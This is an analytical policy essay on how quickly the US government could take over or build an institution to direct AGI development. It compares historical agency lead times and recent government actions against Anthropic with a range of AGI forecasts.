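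The Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused its demands, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged this in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel label based on a different rule.

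The September decision came seven months after the ultimatum. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It gives officials no control over Claude or how Anthropic builds it.

The Commerce Department got faster results in June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department that barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without permission, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the same day that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude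 Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known time the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. OpenAI faced no similar order, but at the government's request it initially limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners approved by the administration. Ghaffary and Eastland call the June directive the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point, but they also report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to models. The department withdrew the order before any court settled that question.

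### What kind of takeover do people expect?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take control late and suddenly, much as it responded to Covid. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies, to convince Washington to act around 2026 or 2027. The companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

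He does not think the researchers would have to become government employees. The companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. But he expects Congress to be involved, because the project would need trillions of dollars, and he suggests the Senate should confirm its key officials. His version would therefore keep two of the slowest steps in creating a new agency.

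Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Dubach points out that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

*Soft Nationalization*, by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, predicts a more gradual process, in which the government adds controls as its security concerns grow but leaves the companies private so that they stay competitive. The events of 2026 fit this account better than a sudden merger. The government restricted two models, asked OpenAI to limit another and negotiated voluntary safety commitments without owning any of the companies. But a series of separate controls may never give it the power to direct AGI development.

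One argument for softer methods is that formal nationalization would be too clumsy if AGI were only a year or two away. The government would have to settle the compensation, liability and antitrust questions that The Cairo Review raises. Buying Anthropic alone at its 2026 valuation would cost about as much as a year of American defence spending. The railroad takeover weakens this argument, because Congress agreed on compensation after the government had taken control. But Wilson already had a law that allowed the takeover, and no comparable law clearly covers AI companies.

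### How often has the government controlled major inventions?

One way to judge whether a takeover is likely is by how often the US government has controlled important new technologies. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled an unpublished list of these technologies from 1880 to 2023, and the figures below come from a slightly adjusted version of it. The government counts as controlling a technology if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and using it. Some technologies had several developers, so they count as fractions.

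| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Low or medium cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

High-cost technologies are those whose development took a share of GDP that would be worth billions of dollars today. AGI is probably one of them. If each high-cost case counts three times as much as the others, the overall rate becomes 31 percent.

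A single case can change these percentages a lot. One more government success among the eight expensive technologies would raise their rate from 38 to 50 percent, and one fewer would lower it to 25 percent. The list also leaves out some obvious candidates, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Still, it suggests that government control of a major invention is fairly common but not the usual outcome.

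Contractors working under government control, an arrangement closer to the one Aschenbrenner expects, produced only 1.7 of the 27.5 technologies. But this figure depends on how one classifies a project. The list counts the Manhattan Project as the government's own work, even though companies and universities ran its main sites.

The rates are weak evidence about lead time because they group technologies that the government took over with those it had directed from the start. Taking over a private company that is close to AGI would be very different from starting a research programme.

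### How much time would a takeover save?

If the government used existing powers, put a serving official in charge and kept the company's researchers, security clearances would be the only step left in the 532-day schedule for a new body of 300 cleared staff. The total would fall to roughly 148 days, or 243 if the researchers waited as long for clearance as other defence contractors have recently.

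Preparing secure premises could then become the slowest step. Under the original schedule, builders could take 360 days after the law was signed without delaying anything, but in a takeover they would have only 148 to 243 days from the start.

A government can order a company to stop training without any of this preparation, so the objection is strongest for a government that only wants a pause. Someone would still have to check that the company had stopped by examining its computers and records. A government that wants to direct the work reaches working capacity only when it can make informed decisions about training runs, and for that it needs supervision, security and staff.

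The June order took effect within hours, but officials took 18 days to decide whether to lift it. Another company had found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified that company as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model. To supervise the model, officials therefore relied on one company to find the problem and on Anthropic, which they were regulating, to help assess it.

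Eighteen days is quick for a government review but may be too slow for directing research. Aschenbrenner expects the situation to change every week once AI systems begin to speed up AI research. If he is right, some decisions would be out of date before officials finished considering them.

The supervisors would also need to be independent of the researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a dedicated team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, separate from the people who manage the risks. It also recommends specialised internal auditors and a group that tracks rival countries' progress. Company staff could help with some of this, but they would have an incentive to report that their own project was safe.

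A government could borrow supervisors, as McAdoo did when he recruited railroad executives, and draw on the AI testing institutes and the Department of Energy's laboratories. That would help, but officials understood railroads much better in 1917 than they understand advanced AI now. The Interstate Commerce Commission had regulated the railroads for 30 years, while the American testing institute opened in 2023 and is still small. McAdoo also decided within five months that he could not leave the railroad presidents in charge.

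On the first day, officials can order a company to improve its security, but the company then has to rebuild computer systems, restrict access and vet its staff. Aschenbrenner, who forecasts a sudden government takeover, expects AGI researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on leaving. He writes that the government would badly need a couple of years to run a crash security programme and build a functioning merged laboratory, so he thinks it would be much better to start early.

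Security rules can get in the way of research. The June order, for example, barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's own models. Many researchers at American AI companies come from abroad. A strict nationality rule could exclude them immediately, while vetting each one would take time.

The government could let people start on less sensitive work while it checks their backgrounds. The Manhattan Project shows both the value and the danger of being flexible about whom to employ. Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, two years before he became an American citizen. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. An AGI project that accepted more risk could start sooner, but one spy might give a rival much of what the government was trying to protect.

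An order to a company does not stop its employees from resigning. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in 2026, workers at other technology companies supported its refusal.

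These cases are better evidence that staff can pressure managers than that many would leave. Only about a dozen Google employees reportedly resigned over the drone contract, and most of the OpenAI staff never had to carry out their threat to leave. They also had other employers to go to. If the government took over all the leading American companies, researchers who objected would have fewer places to continue the same work.

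Leaving researchers on company payrolls would help the government keep them, since federal salaries are far below what they earn now. Some might also stay because they see the project as a national duty, as many scientists did during the Second World War. But many of those scientists left Los Alamos once the war ended, and an AI project might not have a war to motivate its researchers to stay.

Losing staff would matter less if AI systems were already doing most of the research. But the government would then depend heavily on the few people able to check those systems, and most of those people would probably still work for the companies it had just taken over.

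## How do these lead times compare with AGI forecasts?

The newest AGI forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, so the comparison depends mostly on which forecast is right. If something like AGI arrives at the end of 2027, a government that started in December 2026 would have to match NASA's pace to open a new body in time, and the body would still be more than a year from working capacity. If AGI arrives in October 2032, the government could wait until April 2031 and still open a body in time at any of the three historical paces.

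### What are the forecasters predicting?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes forecasts of AI progress, has some of the shortest detailed timelines. In April 2026 its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group shortened its timelines slightly in August.

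An automated coder is not AGI. A company could have one and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running, and the coder might be of little use to a hospital or a law firm.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Most definitions of AGI are less strict, so AGI should arrive no later. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

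They changed their minds largely because of an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance by November.

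Such a surprising result could mean that either the old model or the estimate is wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), cites two economists who find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

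OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as a target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system would also fall short of AGI, because people would still be in charge of research.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

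Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from members of the public, has two relevant questions. In late July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first question requires a single system to pass several older tests of language, mathematics and game playing. The second is much harder, requiring a system to hold a long conversation that expert judges cannot tell from one with a human, do well on coding and exam questions, and assemble a complicated model car. Because of the model car, a forecaster who thinks robots will lag behind chatbots would give a later date. Both medians predate METR's report on Anthropic.

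The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave the latest date, with a median of 2050 in a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the institute's definition, AGI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel did not consider certain, so an unconditional median would be later.

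Some forecasts are too vague to compare with these lead times. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | No |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027, without a major slowdown | No |
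| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, without a major slowdown | Yes, strictly defined |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) | No |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | Yes |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | No |
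| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Yes, including some robotics |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | Better than top experts at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Yes, strictly defined |

### When would a government have to start?

The latest start date is the forecast date minus the lead time. If the trigger happened any later, the institution would not be ready when the milestone arrives. The table uses the middle of each forecast month or year, with two exceptions: it uses the last day of 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and the late end of the range for Hassabis's forecast.

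| Milestone | Opening, NASA's pace (362 days) | Opening, Atomic Energy Commission's pace (513 days) | Opening, Department of Homeland Security's pace (536 days) | Working capacity, Commission's pace (about 980 days) | Working capacity, NASA's pace (1,309 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026 (past) | July 2026 (past) | April 2025 (past) | May 2024 (past) |
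| Supervised AI researcher, March 2028 | March 2027 | October 2026 (past) | September 2026 (past) | July 2025 (past) | August 2024 (past) |
| Automated coder, mid-2028 | July 2027 | February 2027 | January 2027 | October 2025 (past) | November 2024 (past) |
| AGI, October 2029 (Hassabis) | October 2028 | May 2028 | April 2028 | February 2027 | March 2026 (past) |
| AGI, October 2032 (Metaculus) | October 2031 | May 2031 | April 2031 | February 2030 | March 2029 |
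| AGI, mid-2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | July 2049 | February 2049 | January 2049 | October 2047 | November 2046 |

The Commission and the department each took about 17 months to open. With the same lag, a new institution would need a trigger by early 2027 to open in time for a milestone in mid-2028. Even at the Commission's pace, it is already too late for a new institution to reach working capacity by any milestone before 2029.

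The Department of Homeland Security took between 1,448 and about 3,650 days to reach working capacity, depending on the test. At that pace, a body that had to work by October 2032 would need a trigger between October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and October 2028.

These dates would be earlier if the trigger had already happened, and OpenAI's 21 July 2026 disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is a candidate. Counting from that day, a new body would open in July 2027 at NASA's pace, in December 2027 at the Commission's and in January 2028 at the department's. At the Commission's pace, it would reach working capacity in March 2029. But the president has not yet proposed a permanent body. The slowest of the three historical proposals came 268 days after its trigger, so if there is no proposal by mid-April 2027, the response to the breach will have been slower than all three.

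The table includes milestones short of AGI because a government that wants to direct AGI development may need its institution before AGI exists. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a company might reach AGI quickly. An institution that opened a week before AGI would have missed most of the decisions it was supposed to make.

### How far could AI move during the wait?

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

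If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. With a doubling time of four months, that is 2^3 = 8 in a year and 2^4.25, or about 19, in 17 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | 12 months | 17 months | 980 days (the Commission's time to working capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 26-fold | About 500-fold |
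| 4 months | 8-fold | 19-fold | About 260-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 6-fold | 32-fold |

The slowest rate is the long-run trend that METR (2026) calculated in January from models released since 2019. The fastest comes from METR's November update, as reported by Faisal (2026). He writes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that task length grew 19-fold by the time an institution opened at the Commission's pace, a model could do tasks that take a person about 19 work weeks.

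That calculation is uncertain, partly because long time horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer tasks but still found that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The trend also may not continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning. There was little sign of a slowdown by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is 10-fold growth a year, the same rate that the analysis found in the January figures.

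A long time horizon does not mean that a model can do a whole job. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check most of the answers. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

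Naam argues that the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is very large. Using data from inside two AI companies, he calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for vague requests and broken tools, which narrowed the gap.

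OpenAI's figures support part of his argument. Its second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. So the 50 percent horizon for real research at OpenAI was around two to four hours, perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks.

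A gap of 10 to 20 times would close in 13 to 17 months if the real-world horizon also doubled every four months, which is roughly how long the three historical institutions took to open. Naam thinks it would take much longer, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but if he is right, the 19-fold calculation is a poor guide to how much research AI could take over during the wait.

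### Why institutions may be too late

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, almost every start date in the table has passed or soon will. A new body could not make up the time by taking over working laboratories, as the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA did, because none of the AI bodies created since 2023 develops advanced models.

AGI may arrive sooner than the later forecasts suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. If they are making the same mistake about AGI, a forecast of 2050 is too late. But they could underestimate progress on the next benchmark and still be right about how long the hardest parts of human work will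 take to automate.

Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target in October 2025, 29 months ahead, so a proportional delay could move it to as late as early 2033. Applying a pattern from six-month forecasts to a much longer one is crude, but it shows how much extra time an institution might have even if the companies are broadly right.

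William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give another reason to worry about delay in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that once AI can speed up research, it could produce a century of technological progress within a decade or less. Governments would face new weapons, new ways to seize power and other problems in quick succession, and some of their decisions would be hard to reverse. They think people can leave some of these problems until advanced AI can help solve them, but must prepare for others beforehand.

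If a century of progress took ten years, about ten years of technological change at the old rate would happen in the 362 days NASA needed to open, and about 27 years of change in the 980 days the Commission needed to reach working capacity. The dangers an institution was designed to address could therefore change before it opened. This assumes that AI would speed up all of science and industry, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI will perform well on coding tasks, because laboratory experiments and factories may not speed up nearly as much.

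### Why they may be in time

The wide range of forecasts is a reason not to give up on building institutions. Some people who expect rapid progress still think the AI Futures Project's forecasts are too aggressive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AGI takes longer. By that standard, a government should take emergency measures now and also start building an institution that may take five years to work.

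Warnings may also come well before AGI. The Hugging Face breach and METR's report both came while people were still running AI research. But early warnings help only if governments respond to them. Half of the lead time for the Department of Homeland Security had passed before President Bush proposed the department.

Governments could also slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman researcher in 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Suppose the trigger comes on 1 January 2027 and a superhuman researcher would otherwise arrive on 31 December 2027. A body set up at the Department of Homeland Security's pace would open on 20 June 2028, so a pause of almost six months would let it open first. A body that reached working capacity at the Commission's pace would need a pause of about 20 months.

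Existing bodies could order a pause before a new institution is set up, but only if the president were willing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. The Indian Express reports that President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The companies' support would still matter, because a pause would be easier to enforce if most of them accepted it.

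### Why a comparison of medians misleads

Comparing one typical lead time with one typical AGI date is not enough to tell whether institutions will be ready. People already misread single dates from forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later had to add a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median if a forecast peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later dates.

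An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that a government has just decided to build an institution, and that three dates for AGI are possible:

- a 30 percent chance that it arrives in 1 year
- a 40 percent chance that it arrives in 6 years
- a 30 percent chance that it arrives in 24 years

The time to working capacity is also uncertain, with a 25 percent chance of being 2 years, a 50 percent chance of 4 and a 25 percent chance of 8. For now, we assume that the two are independent.

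The median AGI date is 6 years away and the median time to working capacity is 4 years, so a comparison of medians puts the institution two years ahead. The full calculation is less reassuring:

| AGI arrives in | Chance of this date | Chance that the institution is ready first | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 years | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 24 years | 30% | 100% | 30% |
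| **Total** | **100%** | | **60%** |

The institution has a 40 percent chance of being late, even though the medians give it two years to spare.

If the middle AGI date is 3 years away instead of 6, the median institution is ready a year too late. Only the two-year build would be finished by that date, so the overall chance of being ready in time becomes 0.4 × 25% + 0.3 × 100% = 40 percent. Comparing the medians now gives "too late" instead of "in time", but the chance of being ready has fallen only from 60 to 40 percent.

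The two quantities are probably not independent. If the prospect of AGI within a year frightened the government into finishing in nine months, the first row of the table would change from certain failure to certain success, and the total would rise from 60 to 90 percent. None of the three historical institutions even opened that quickly, so finishing in nine months would take an effort closer to the emergency programmes of 1942 and 2020. A sudden jump in AI could also slow the government down by leaving officials confused about what had happened and what kind of body they needed.

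The same arithmetic can show how much preparation would help. Suppose Congress settles the legal powers in advance and agencies keep a reserve of cleared staff, together halving every build time, to 1, 2 and 4 years. If the middle date for AGI is 6 years away, the chance of being ready rises from 60 to 70 percent. If it is 3 years away, the chance rises from 40 to 60 percent. All of the gain comes from the case in which AGI arrives on the middle date, because an institution that takes one year to build is still too late for AGI in one year, and one that takes eight would have been ready for AGI in 24 years anyway.
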